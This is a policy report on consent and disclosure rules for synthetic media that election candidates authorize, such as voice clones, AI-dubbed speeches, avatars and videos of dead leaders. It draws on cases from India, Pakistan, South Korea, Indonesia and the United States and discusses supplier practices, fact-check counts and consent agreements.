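# Disclosure and Consent Rules for Synthetic Media Authorized by Election Candidates

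## What candidate-authorized synthetic media is and whose interests it touches

In April 2024, a contractor in the Indian city of Ajmer filmed Shakti Singh Rathore, a local politician in the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), talking in front of a green screen. The footage was for building a digital copy of Rathore that could address some 300,000 potential voters by name, according to WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024). Rathore had agreed to this, but some of the voters were unlikely to realize they were dealing with software.

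Synthetic media is audio, images or video that AI has generated or substantially altered to look or sound like a real recording. Candidate-authorized synthetic media is synthetic media that a candidate or party makes, commissions or approves for its own campaign. The definition includes parties because people who are not candidates, such as Rathore in 2024, also campaign with clones. A hostile deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something without that person's agreement, usually to harm them.

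The word "deepfake" alone does little to distinguish these. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan about political uses of AI for *Generative Propaganda*. They note that journalists and researchers apply the word to non-consensual images, to any believable AI depiction of a person, and sometimes to everything a generative model produces. They sort portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. They reserve "deep fake" for attacks that hide the use of AI, and use "auth fakes" for flattering portrayals that hide it but have the candidate's approval, such as a speech dubbed into another language. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, uses a similar grid but calls realistic positive portrayals "glowfakes" and realistic negative ones "darkfakes". "Fabrication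 with consent", a phrase from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), describes candidate-authorized synthetic media about as exactly as a short phrase can.

A campaign can also pay for a hostile deepfake of someone else, though. In 2026 Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an ad in which AI versions of the sitting governor, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, talk in a park in a way that makes both look bad. Goldin (2026) reported in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that small text names Blakeman's campaign as the payer but nothing mentions AI, despite a New York law that requires it. That ad fits both definitions. The questions specific to authorized material arise when a campaign depicts its own candidate, an ally, or a dead person, who can neither agree nor refuse.

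### How cloning, dubbing and avatars work

In the older sense, a voice clone is a model trained on recordings of one person that can speak any text in that person's voice. Newer systems instead use a general model trained on speech by many people. When used, the model takes a short sample of the target voice, converts it to a string of numbers that captures how the person sounds (a speaker embedding), and speaks the requested text in a matching voice. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a freely downloadable model of this kind that was trained on more than five million hours of speech and needs about three seconds of the target voice. Supplying a transcript with the sample helps the copy keep the person's rhythm and intonation. *X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no transcript and can use a sample in one language to generate speech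 in any of 30. Both kinds count as voice clones, but a rule that defines cloning as "training a model on a person's voice" would miss the newer one.

Poor recordings do little to prevent voice cloning. The tests in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) used real samples with noise, echo or unclear speech. The copies scored between 74 and 77 percent on similarity to the original speaker, with word error rates below 2 percent. An old cassette of a rally may well be enough to recreate a leader's voice.

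AI dubbing translates a recorded speech and reproduces it in the speaker's own cloned voice, often with matched lip movements. The only input it strictly needs is the original recording. Raju and Konam (2025), in *End-to-End Indian Language Dubbing with Zero-Shot Speaker Preservation*, set out the steps for a system that handles English and nine Indian languages, Hindi and Tamil among them:

1. Separate the voice from music and background noise.
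2. Transcribe it.
3. Mark who is speaking, and when.
4. Translate the text.
5. Synthesize the translation, using the original voice track as the sample.
6. Mix the new voice back in with the old background.

An operator can edit the transcript and the translation along the way.

Length is the awkward part. Sarvam, an Indian company that dubs Prime Minister Narendra Modi's monthly address into 11 languages, gives the example of a phrase that takes two seconds in English and might take three in Hindi or one and a half in Tamil. The video, meanwhile, stays the same length. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *X-Dubbing*, estimate how long a translation will take to speak by counting syllables:

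$$T_{\text{dub}} = T \times \frac{n_{\text{dub}}}{n} \times \frac{v}{v_{\text{dub}}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the original recording, $T_{\text{dub}}$ is the estimated length of the dub, $n$ and $n_{\text{dub}}$ are the syllable counts of the original and the translation, and $v$ and $v_{\text{dub}}$ are the average syllables per second in each language. As an illustration, if a 60-second speech has 420 syllables, its translation has 504, and both languages average 7 syllables a second, the dub would last an estimated 72 seconds, which is 12 seconds too long.

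Choi and colleagues reword translations that run too long. Their system drafts several translations, renders each one as speech, and scores the results on timing, translation quality and lip match. It then uses the scores to train the translator to prefer wordings that fit. They tested the system on short clips of French talks dubbed into English, but the implication for consent applies to other languages too. A candidate who approves a dub made this way approves sentences that software chose partly for their length, possibly in a language she cannot check.

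A dubber can also leave the video unchanged and fit the speech to it, or use software to redraw the mouth to match the new words. Redrawing requires a separate video for each language, and Choi and colleagues note that the redrawn lips can clash with the speaker's head movements and gestures.

A talking avatar starts from a picture of a person and needs no performance. The model in Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), which anyone can download, takes one image, a recording of speech and a written prompt describing manner and emotion. It generates video in five-second pieces of 125 frames, and each piece after the first draws on a compressed memory of the earlier frames, which keeps a long video consistent. The speech can come from a voice clone. A single photograph gives the model only one angle and one expression, so these avatars lack the person's talking rhythm and habitual expressions.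 *Avatar V* (2026) describes a model that captures both from reference video.

Campaign suppliers in 2024 often worked from much more than a photograph and three seconds of audio. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the contractor who filmed Rathore, explained in the Harvard Political Review's *Shaping Robust AI Regulation* that he records 15 to 30 minutes of video, plus a separate clip in which the politician consents, and then trains a model to move the lower part of the face. Such a session is hard to arrange without the person's agreement, but a photograph and a few seconds of audio can be obtained without it. Even in 2024, WIRED reported, one set of campaign calls used a clone of Modi's voice built from speeches available online. A convincing clone is therefore poor evidence that the person shown or heard agreed to it.

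### Who has a stake

The depicted person is the one whose face or voice the material reproduces, living or dead. That person has an interest in avoiding harm, but Kirkpatrick (2026) argues in *Deepfakes at Face Value* that a deepfake can wrong someone without harming them. He says it does so by usurping a person's authority over how others may use their image, treating their biometric features as raw material for generating things they never did. Even a flattering clone can wrong someone in this way. If he is right, consent removes most of the wrong for living people, because an unauthorized maker takes away their right to decide.

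Because the dead cannot consent, *From Principles to Practices* (2024), a collection of case studies on the Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media, includes a suggestion from the nonprofit WITNESS that makers contact relatives or the estate. Relatives and parties do not always agree, however. Synthetic calls in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, a Tamil leader who died in 2016, had her party's permission but not her family's.

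Campaigns want to reach more voters. One supplier told WIRED that a call centre staffed by people costs about 4 rupees a call, roughly eight times the price of an AI call. Dubbed speeches also reach people who do not share a language with the candidate. But campaigns can be harmed if they are caught using AI deceptively. The Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed often made their use of AI obvious to lower the legal and reputational risk.

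Voters' main interest is knowing whether the candidate actually said the words attributed to them. Voters also benefit from hearing a candidate in a language they understand, which is a reason to be careful about bans. They may also not want to be contacted at all. Recipient consent, the voter's agreement to receive a call or message, protects that last interest and is separate from the depicted person's agreement to be cloned. It is important in the United States, where, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that cloned voices in robocalls fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts unsolicited automated calls.

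Synthetic media can affect rival candidates even when it doesn't imitate them. An opponent with a bigger budget can use a clone to greet every voter by name, and candidates who follow the rules are at a disadvantage if others ignore them. Common use of clones also makes it easier to disown a genuine recording. Waghre describes the head of the BJP's IT cell trying to dismiss real videos as synthetic.

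Governments give duties to platforms and phone networks that carry the material even though they didn't make it, partly because they are few and easy to find. The main example is India's Information Technology rules for online platforms (the IT Rules), which the government amended in February 2026 to cover synthetic media. A phone network has fewer ways to disclose synthetic media than a video platform, since an ordinary voice call has no screen to show a notice.

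### Consent and disclosure protect different people

Consent protects the depicted person and disclosure protects the voter, and a campaign can satisfy one without the other. Before India's 2023 state elections, iToConnect delivered 20 million AI-generated calls in Telugu for 15 politicians. The politicians were the clients, so they almost certainly consented. Voters then came to party offices, pleased that the candidate had called them and unaware that they had been listening to AI. "Delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception," Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told WIRED.

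Voters can also be told that a video is synthetic when the candidate it shows never consented to it. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) gives the example of a fabricated video in which a candidate confesses to taking a bribe. In many US states, that video can stay in circulation as long as it carries an AI warning.

Gregory lists content as a problem alongside consent and disclosure. A labelled clone of a candidate who has fully consented can still be used to spread lies, just as the candidate can lie in person. With or without AI, such lies are left to ordinary election law, which may not address them.

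### What a rule-maker can do

A rule-maker can require consent, require a label, forbid the material, or leave it alone. A label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered the content; the usual term in US law is "disclaimer". Any labelling rule needs a trigger, the legal test for whether content must carry the label. Some rules also require provenance metadata, machine-readable information in the file about how the content was made and by whom or with what tool. Metadata helps investigators and platforms, but a voter watching the video does not see it.

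Election deepfake laws vary widely. By June 2026, 31 US states had them, the Kansas Press Association reports. Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a warning. Singapore bans manipulated online election advertising that contains realistic but false representations of candidates, according to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026). Argentina has no election-specific law on misleading content, although both candidates in its 2023 presidential race used AI to make deepfakes for their campaigns.

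Election commissions can move faster than parliaments, though often with less legal force. The Election Commission of India (ECI), which runs national and state elections, has sent parties three advisories. According to Waghre's summary, the ECI asked parties in May 2024 to remove unlawful material within three hours of notice, asked for labels in January 2025, and in October 2025 prohibited the use of a person's likeness or voice without consent and told parties to keep records. Courts mostly judge rules that others have written, and in the United States they have been wary of broad bans on political speech. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) is unusual because it both writes and enforces the rules on campaign advertising. Platforms set their own terms for what users may post, in addition to any legal requirements.

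Some serious commentators favor leaving candidate-authorized synthetic media alone. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* reports that Indian parties spent an estimated US$50 million on authorized AI content in the 2024 election and concludes that consensual uses are likely to make democracy more accessible. The evidence on translation supports this conclusion fairly well. The evidence on personal calls is weaker because the consent is the politician's, and the essay barely discusses people who never learned that the caller was a machine.

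### An invented campaign

A fixed example makes the rules easier to compare. Imagine an Indian candidate whose late father was a chief minister, the head of a state government. Her campaign has three items ready:

- (a) a 60-second speech that she recorded in Hindi, dubbed into Tamil in her own voice;
- (b) a 30-second phone call in her cloned voice that greets each voter by name;
- (c) a 20-second vertical video, 1080 by 1920 pixels, in which her late father asks for votes.

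The dubbed speech is based on one the candidate gave herself. She chose the argument, and the software translated her words into Tamil and generated the sound of her saying them.

The phone call has nothing comparable behind it. She approves one script, and the system produces a slightly different recording for every name on the list, far more than she or her staff could listen to. The call is also the only item that reaches people on their own phones without their opening anything, so recipient consent matters most here.

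The father's video needs only a photograph, some archive audio and a script, and he said none of the words. He cannot agree to it. His daughter is an obvious person to ask on his behalf, but she is also the candidate the video is meant to help elect.

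## How campaigns have cloned living candidates

The dubbed speech in the invented campaign has a real precedent. In February 2020, shortly before Delhi's state assembly election, the city's BJP leader, Manoj Tiwari, appeared to address voters in English and in Haryanvi, which is spoken in neighbouring Haryana. He is not proficient in either. Politicians have since used synthetic copies of themselves to greet voters by name, speak from prison, seem friendlier, and appear at more rallies than they could attend in person.

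### Reaching voters in other languages

Tiwari recorded his message once, in Hindi, and the political strategist Sagar Vishnoi made the other versions. Software redrew Tiwari's mouth, but a dubbing artist imitated his voice, so a rule limited to voice clones would not have covered the video.

A BJP official claimed at the time that the videos had reached about 15 million people through 5,800 WhatsApp groups. A WhatsApp group could then hold at most 256 members, so these groups had fewer than 1.5 million members in total. The remaining 13.5 million or so people would have had to receive the videos through forwarding, which nobody measured.

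The videos had no label identifying them as synthetic. Godbole (2024) reported in *India* that some viewers later told Vishnoi he should have added a disclaimer or a watermark. Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* adds that the video gained traction because people believed Tiwari was really speaking several languages. Even if the translation was perfect, those voters had a false belief about the candidate.

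At a gathering in December 2023 to celebrate the links between the state of Tamil Nadu and the northern city of Varanasi, Prime Minister Modi asked the audience to put on earphones and announced a new AI technology. They heard a live Tamil translation as he spoke. Nobody in the hall could have thought that he was speaking Tamil, because they could see him speaking Hindi. The system was Bhashini, which the Indian government built. According to Schneier on Security, the BJP has also used it since 2022 to add voiceovers in eight languages to Modi's speeches in his mobile app. A voiceover in a stock voice is machine interpretation, not a clone of the speaker's voice.

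In October 2023 Eric Adams, then the mayor of New York, disclosed that the city had been calling residents with messages in his cloned voice, in languages that included Spanish, Mandarin and Yiddish. The calls advertised things like city hiring events and did not tell listeners that the voice was generated by software. Adams said people had stopped him in the street to remark on the languages he spoke. The calls were government business, so a rule limited to campaign advertising would not cover them, even though they misled future voters in the same way as Tiwari's videos.

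### Addressing each voter

The contractor Divyendra Singh Jadoun filmed the BJP worker Shakti Singh Rathore in Ajmer to make a digital copy that could talk to voters about their government benefits as well as greet them by name. Schneier on Security describes BJP workers like Rathore sending voters WhatsApp videos about the benefits each had received, then asking for their vote. These messages require a list of who received what, and they remind voters that the ruling party's workers have that information.

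Reports of the scale differ. WIRED put it at about 300,000 potential voters. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) lists a $24,000 investment in personalized videos and phone calls to reach 1.2 million people, and records that the material carried no AI disclaimer. The larger figure may include the calls and the smaller one only the video. The cost per person comes to two US cents using the larger figure and eight using the smaller.

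The opposition Congress party bought the same service in November 2023, when Jadoun's company cloned the voice of one of its state leaders for personal audio messages to potential voters. Parties also used clones to address their own volunteers. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) describes WhatsApp videos in which a party leader spoke to individual BJP volunteers in Rajasthan by name. These volunteers had at least joined the party and could ask a colleague whether a video was real, unlike a voter who receives a cloned call at home.

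Some calls could also respond to what voters said. *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024) describes a sample, shown by Jadoun, in which an avatar addresses voters by name in their own language and asks what problems their area has. Jadoun called these two-way agents "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes". A politician can approve a script, but a two-way agent composes its sentences during the call, so he has approved the voice and a general message but not the actual words.

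### Speaking for someone in jail or too ill to appear

Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had been in prison since August 2023 when his party held an online rally that December. He passed notes to the party through his lawyers, staff turned them into a speech in his style, and the party played it in a clone of his voice over old footage. A caption identified the audio as an AI voice based on his notes. In February 2024, after the general election, the party used the same method for a victory speech.

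Of the cases here, this one probably gives voters the most benefit with the least deception. Without the clone, they would have heard nothing from Khan, and the caption disclosed that the voice was AI-generated and that the words were based on his notes. But viewers had to trust the party's claim about the notes. They had reason for caution, since Outlook India reports that other videos circulated during the same election in which Khan and his colleagues appeared to announce a boycott of the vote. Khan was in prison and could not appear in public to say which videos were his. An "AI voice" label would have been accurate on either kind of video. The words "based on his notes" distinguished them, but only someone with access to Khan could have checked that claim.

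Arvind Kejriwal, the chief minister of Delhi, was also in jail when workers of his Aam Aadmi Party released two clones of his voice in March 2024. Dhanuraj and colleagues record that both carried an AI disclaimer. Few other Indian examples from that year did.

During the 2024 campaign, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) released an AI video in which Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, a former chief minister of West Bengal, urges people to "save the country and the state", as described in New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*. Bhattacharjee was 80 and too unwell to appear in public, and he died that August. Gupta and Mathews group the video with those of the late Tamil leaders M. Karunanidhi and J. Jayalalithaa, and object that such uses exploit the elderly and the dead without their consent. That is true by definition for the dead, but whether Bhattacharjee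 consented is a question of fact, and they offer no evidence on it. Someone could have asked him, since he was alive. A rule that treats him as one of the "deceased leaders" because the videos look alike would let a party skip that step.

### Softening an image

South Korea's People Power Party put a talking avatar of its presidential candidate, Yoon Suk-yeol, online on 1 January 2022. Yoon recorded more than 3,000 sentences, about 20 hours of audio and video, which a local company used to train the avatar. Members of the public sent questions to "AI Yoon", and campaign staff wrote its replies, which included jokes and slang. Yoon, a former prosecutor, had a stiff manner, and the party wanted him to seem more relaxed to younger voters.

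The National Election Commission allowed the avatar provided that the campaign identified it as AI and that it did not spread false information. Viewers therefore knew they were not watching Yoon, but the disclosure did not address the impression the avatar gave of his personality. They could still come away thinking that Yoon was funny when a staff writer had written the jokes. Politicians have always had speechwriters, but they usually have to deliver the lines themselves.

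Prabowo Subianto, who won Indonesia's presidency in February 2024, is a former special forces general whom rights groups accuse of abuses in the 1990s. His campaign used an AI image generator to make a chubby-cheeked cartoon of him, which appeared on billboards, in TikTok videos and on clothing. Because nobody could mistake the cartoon for a photograph, it falls outside this report's definition of synthetic media and outside any rule that covers only realistic content, even though it may have done more for its candidate's image than most realistic clones.

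During the 2024 campaign, someone made an AI video of Modi dancing on a stage, and Modi reposted it and praised the creativity. His campaign did not commission the clip, but by sharing it with approval he arguably brought it within "makes, commissions or approves". Rule-makers should decide in advance whether a repost counts, because reposting is an easy way for a candidate to use unlabeled material that somebody else made.

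### Being in many places at once

In April 2026 the actor C. Joseph Vijay, who founded the Tamil Nadu party Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam, appeared as a hologram in the town of Kumbakonam to speak in support of his candidate R. Vinoth. Vinoth told reporters that he had asked a firm about using AI and that the firm had suggested the hologram. People were watching it "as though it is his real self", he said, according to Khaleej Times' *Use of AI, deepfakes, holograms to woo voters raises concerns* (2026).

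Holograms do not always involve AI. Dhanuraj and colleagues note that Modi appeared at rallies as a 3-D projection in 2014, six years before Tiwari's videos. The audience in Kumbakonam saw the same kind of thing whether the firm projected a recording of Vijay or a generated figure, but an AI rule would apply only to the generated figure. In Sikkim in 2024, campaign workers for the chief minister, Prem Singh Tamang, did something similar with less equipment, going door to door with a QR code that let people hear his message and take a selfie with him.

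### How the Indian trade worked in 2024

Jadoun's company, Polymath, had nine employees and was six months old when Shukla visited. Jadoun had taught himself to code during the pandemic and started with a viral Instagram account. Another supplier, Senthil Nayagam's Muonium, came out of the south Indian film business. Firms like these handled a job in roughly the following stages.

The politician first sat for a recording session of 15 to 30 minutes and recorded a separate consent clip. Reported prices ran to tens of thousands of rupees for a voice clone and between 100,000 and 200,000 rupees (about US$1,200 to 2,400) for an avatar connected to a messaging system. Computing accounted for little of the cost. Jadoun told Shukla that a face swap that had once taken him seven days now took under three minutes, needed one source image, and cost less than five dollars. A client paying $2,000 was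 paying mostly for the session, lip-syncing the names, and delivery.

Suppliers turned work away at the script stage. Jadoun said his firm refused half of its assignments (Zaffar and Abdulla, 2024, *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election*), and New Lines Magazine reported 50 to 70 refusals since the previous year. One client asked him to turn a genuine, damaging video of the client's own candidate into a convincing fake so that the candidate could dismiss the original. On paper, that is candidate-authorized synthetic media with full consent from the person depicted. Jadoun stopped taking political projects after the second of the seven phases of voting because of what parties were asking for, according to the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM.

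Accounts of the trade give little detail about how politicians approve the finished messages. The consent clip records a politician agreeing to have his face and voice copied, but not that he has heard what the copy will say. He or a colleague who knows the language can watch a single dubbed speech, but nobody can review every message in a personalized run. Jadoun told Zaffar and Abdulla that his company once sent personal messages from a party leader to a million party workers within hours. At ten seconds each, a million messages would take one person almost four months of continuous listening.

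The client supplied the voter list and any other details the messages mentioned, such as benefits. The system generated one file per name, and the files went out over WhatsApp or as phone calls. WhatsApp suited the BJP especially well because its volunteers already ran a huge network of groups there. Outsiders can inspect little of this material. Anyone can record a television advertisement, which has a single version, but a personal video is stored on one voter's phone, and no copy of a call exists unless someone records it.

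Disclosure depended on each supplier's own ethics. During the election, Vishnoi, Nayagam and other suppliers agreed among themselves to state clearly when audio, video or images were AI-generated, and to refuse unethical requests. Shukla doubted that these notices achieved much, because few viewers understood them and people kept sharing entertaining clips from friends. Rathore's messages, which came from the best-known of these suppliers, had no notice.

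### The 50 million dollars and the millions of calls

Nearly every account of the 2024 election repeats that Indian parties spent 50 million dollars on AI content. The figure comes from an article in the technology publication Rest of World. Outlook India, citing that article, reports cautiously that parties *may be spending up to* that amount. On 24 May 2024, Shukla wrote that they were estimated to spend *over* 50 million. By 11 June, in an essay with the security researcher Bruce Schneier, she wrote that parties *had spent* an estimated 50 million. Dhanuraj and colleagues cited that essay in November. The figure thus changed from a maximum to a minimum to a total within about three weeks, without any new data.

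None of these writers explains the method or says what counts as AI content. At $24,000 a job, the price Rathore reportedly paid, $50 million would buy roughly 2,080 jobs, or just under four for each of the 543 seats in the lower house. That is possible, since India has more than 2,600 parties, but it is hard to reconcile with technology journalist Aroon Deep's description in New Lines Magazine of parties working "on a pilot basis" in some constituencies. The sum would also be about 0.3 percent of the $16 billion that the Centre for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, expected the whole election to cost. The $50 million figure is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude, and possibly a high one.

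Counts of AI calls are less reliable. Pasricha (2024), in *AI, deepfakes, social media influencers*, wrote on 22 May that AI images, audio and video had helped politicians connect with tens of thousands of voters. Two days later Godbole wrote, without naming a source, that campaigns had made millions of AI voice calls before voting began. iToConnect's figure of 20 million calls in Telugu during the 2023 state elections can at least be traced to an identifiable company and a known set of clients. But a seller has a strong reason to quote a large number, and people may not have listened to the calls they received. The 2024 total could plausibly lie anywhere from several million to well above iToConnect's figure.

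### What fact-checkers counted

Before India's 2024 election, many people expected a flood of deepfakes. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur whose department built a detection tool, expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 of them. He received between 800 and 1,000 over three months, according to *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024), which analyzes the fact-checks of the Indian organization BOOM. Logically Facts (2024), another Indian fact-checking organization, also analyzed its own fact-checks. Gupta and Mathews cite a figure from Project Shakti, a coalition of fact-checkers and publishers that Google funded, and one from *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) for viral messages on the phones of 500 internet users in the state of Uttar Pradesh. That study used a sample of about two million WhatsApp messages.

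| Who counted | What they counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob, for BOOM | 258 election fact-checks, March to May 2024 | 12 items, 4.7% |
| Logically Facts | 224 election fact-checks, February to early June 2024 | 8 items, 3.6% |
| Project Shakti | Election stories that it reviewed | 2% |
| Garimella and Chauchard | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in Uttar Pradesh | 1% |

Old or unrelated footage made up 43 percent of the false claims in each of the first two sets. Of BOOM's 12 AI items, nine were voice clones and three were deepfake videos. This fits what the trade was selling, because a cloned voice over existing pictures is the cheapest thing to make.

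The first three rows depend on what fact-checkers chose to look at, and Logically Facts warns that its selection may not represent misinformation as a whole. The WhatsApp sample avoids that bias, but it covers one state and only messages that had already gone viral.

The percentages have a more basic limitation for candidate-authorized material, because the fact-checkers counted only false claims. Rathore's copy makes no claim to debunk when it asks a voter in Ajmer for support, and neither does a phone call from a cloned candidate, even if the voter wrongly believes a human is calling. Twenty million such calls could go out without changing any number in the table. People often cite the low percentages as evidence both that hostile deepfakes did not dominate Indian misinformation in 2024 and that voters encountered little synthetic campaigning, but they are decent evidence only for the first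 and almost no evidence for the second.

### From experiment to routine by 2026

The Indian journalist Nilesh Christopher told New Lines Magazine that 2024 was "the year of AI experiments". By the state elections of April and May 2026 in Tamil Nadu, West Bengal, Assam, Kerala and Puducherry, the experimental phase was largely over. Khaleej Times cited political sources in Tamil Nadu who said every party there was using AI-generated campaign songs, and reported that parties increasingly relied on companies that supply generative AI. The parties aimed their AI content at first-time voters and at Tamils working in the Gulf. One party used an AI-generated version of C. N. Annadurai, who died decades ago, to ask for votes.

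In 2024, a campaign that did not label its synthetic media broke, at most, its supplier's voluntary pledge. In 2026, Tamil Nadu's chief electoral officer told parties that synthetic campaign material must carry a label such as "AI-generated", but fact-checkers still found parties posting videos without one.

No official body has counted synthetic campaign media in 2024 or 2026, so nobody can say how much its use grew. The reports do show a change in who uses it. In 2024 journalists could name the handful of suppliers and politicians involved, and by 2026 a state-level candidate like Vinoth could call a firm and choose from a menu.

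### American candidates in 2026

In the United States, the visible growth has been in attack ads. According to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material in the 2026 election cycle, most of which did not disclose it to voters. Examples include Bruce Blakeman's video of Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani and a deepfake from the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico (Walker, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, 2026).

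Brumfiel (2026), in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*, reported in September that many candidates appeared to be using AI to boost themselves as well as to make opponents look bad. Boosting can mean adding a generated crowd or a prettier sunset behind a real candidate, without cloning the candidate. The total of 220 covers AI-generated material of every kind, so it does not separate clones from these other uses.

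In a clear American example from October 2025, Andrew Cuomo, then running for mayor of New York City, released an ad in which AI versions of him drive a subway train and wash the windows of a skyscraper. The joke was that he could not do those jobs but could run the city. The scenes were plainly invented, and Cuomo was the only real person about whom they could have misled viewers. American campaigns have less reason than Indian ones to clone their own candidates because most voters share a language with the candidate, and federal restrictions on cloned voices in automated calls make personalized calls legally risky.

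### Whether any of it won votes

Nobody knows how campaigns' use of AI affects election results. An essay on Schneier on Security calls Indian campaigns' spending on AI "largely successful" but offers no measure of success, and notes that the BJP, the party with the most elaborate AI operation, lost its majority. Less than two weeks before the American vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral effect was yet to be seen.

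Election results do not show whether clones help candidates win. Yoon won by less than one percentage point, so almost anything his campaign did, including the avatar, could have decided the race. Prabowo won with about 58 percent and had the outgoing president's son as his running mate. Candidates backed by Khan's party took more seats than any other group in Pakistan, but his imprisonment was itself a reason to vote for them. By contrast, Tiwari's BJP won 8 of Delhi's 70 seats in 2020, Kejriwal's party won none of Delhi's seats in 2024, and Bhattacharjee's party won none in West Bengal. Campaigns that are short of money or whose leader is in jail may also be the most likely to try a clone, which would make clones look useless even if they helped.

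A campaign could test fairly cheaply whether cloned calls win votes. India publishes results for individual polling stations, each serving a neighbourhood of perhaps a thousand voters. A party with a few hundred thousand calls to make could randomly assign the voters at each polling station to receive the cloned call, an ordinary recorded message from the same politician, or no call, and then compare vote shares. The comparison with the ordinary recording is the important one, because voters may respond to being called at all, whether or not the voice is cloned. If a party has run such a test, it has had good commercial reasons to keep the result private.

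## Obtaining and recording consent from the living

The consent clip that Indian suppliers record would help if a politician later denied agreeing to be cloned, but it would not settle whether he had agreed to a particular use, such as a phone call in Bengali or a video attacking a former ally.

Published consent forms can also omit details about how a replica will be used. Microsoft's custom voice service has the speaker record a sentence that gives their name, names the company, and acknowledges that the company will make and use a synthetic version of their voice. The service then checks that the same person made the training recordings. This makes it hard to clone a stranger's voice, but the sentence does not mention scripts, languages or dates. California set a higher standard for performers in 2024 with AB 2602. If a contract lets someone use a digital replica in place of work the performer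 would have done in person, it must describe the intended uses reasonably specifically. Otherwise, a court will not enforce that part of the contract unless a lawyer or union represented the performer.

The closest Indian standard is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which *Deepfakes during elections* (Forum on Information and Democracy, 2024) lists among the general laws that may apply to deepfakes. The Act requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. But its main duties take effect only in May 2027, and it does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. A party could argue that this exception covers the speeches on a politician's own YouTube channel, which could be used to clone her voice.

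### What the agreement should settle

Consent has to come from the person depicted. But the party is often the customer and also decides who gets nominated, so a candidate may find it hard to refuse. A campaign can reduce the pressure by waiting until the nomination is final to ask.

The agreement should name the recordings that the supplier may use. Newer systems need only a few seconds of speech, so even outtakes and chat between takes in a studio session could serve as samples. The speaker's agreement may not be enough for archive material, because a broadcaster may own the copyright in an old interview.

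A candidate who reads Hindi but not Tamil can approve the Hindi script herself, but someone who doesn't work for the supplier should translate the Tamil version back into Hindi for her. The agreement should list the permitted languages and specify whether the supplier may shorten or reword a translation to fit the video. It should also specify whether the clone may hold conversations, because nobody can show her those words beforehand.

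Indian politicians change parties often, and a party that still holds a defector's clone could make it praise the leader he just left. The simplest protection is for consent to expire when voting ends, or earlier if the person leaves the party. Consent meant to continue after death raises the separate problems of cloning dead leaders.

If someone withdraws consent, a campaign can stop generating and sending messages and can delete posts from its own accounts, but it cannot remove videos already saved on voters' phones. The agreement should therefore set a deadline, such as 24 hours, for each step the campaign can take, and not promise more.

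Someone also has to be responsible for the clone after the election. Zaffar and Abdulla report that Jadoun worked for India's "two main parties" as well as regional ones, so one small firm may hold the voices of rival leaders. The supplier can delete the trained model behind the older kind of clone, but the newer kind may have no separate model, only a sample and the string of numbers computed from it, possibly stored in an account with another company. A clause requiring the supplier to "delete the model" would not cover the sample or the numbers.

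### Recording approval of each output

*Contaminating level-playing field* (Joy, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the ECI told parties to keep internal records of all AI-generated campaign material, including creator details and timestamps, and to produce them on request. Such a record shows who made a file and when, but not whether the depicted person approved it. A fuller entry would add the script, any translation and back-translation, the name of the person who approved the result, and a cryptographic hash of the final file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so an investigator can check whether a voter received the file the candidate approved.

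One entry per file works for a single dubbed speech. For a personalized run, the candidate can approve the script and then have staff listen to a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of the recordings is faulty, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one faulty recording is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one call in a hundred garbles the voter's name or drops a word, a sample of 300 calls has a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad call. Listening to the sample takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds per call, compared with 2,500 hours for a full run of 300,000. For a fault that affects one call in a thousand, the same chance of detection requires about 3,000 calls, or 25 hours of listening.

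### How the law uses consent

The ECI's October 2025 advisory, as Joy reports it, prohibits content that is "unlawful" and that misrepresents someone's identity, appearance or voice without that person's consent, if voters are reasonably likely to be misled. This is narrower than the general ban on using a person's likeness without consent that some summaries describe, because whoever alleges a breach must show that the content is likely to mislead as well as that consent was lacking. If "unlawful" is a separate condition, the clause forbids only what some other law already forbids.

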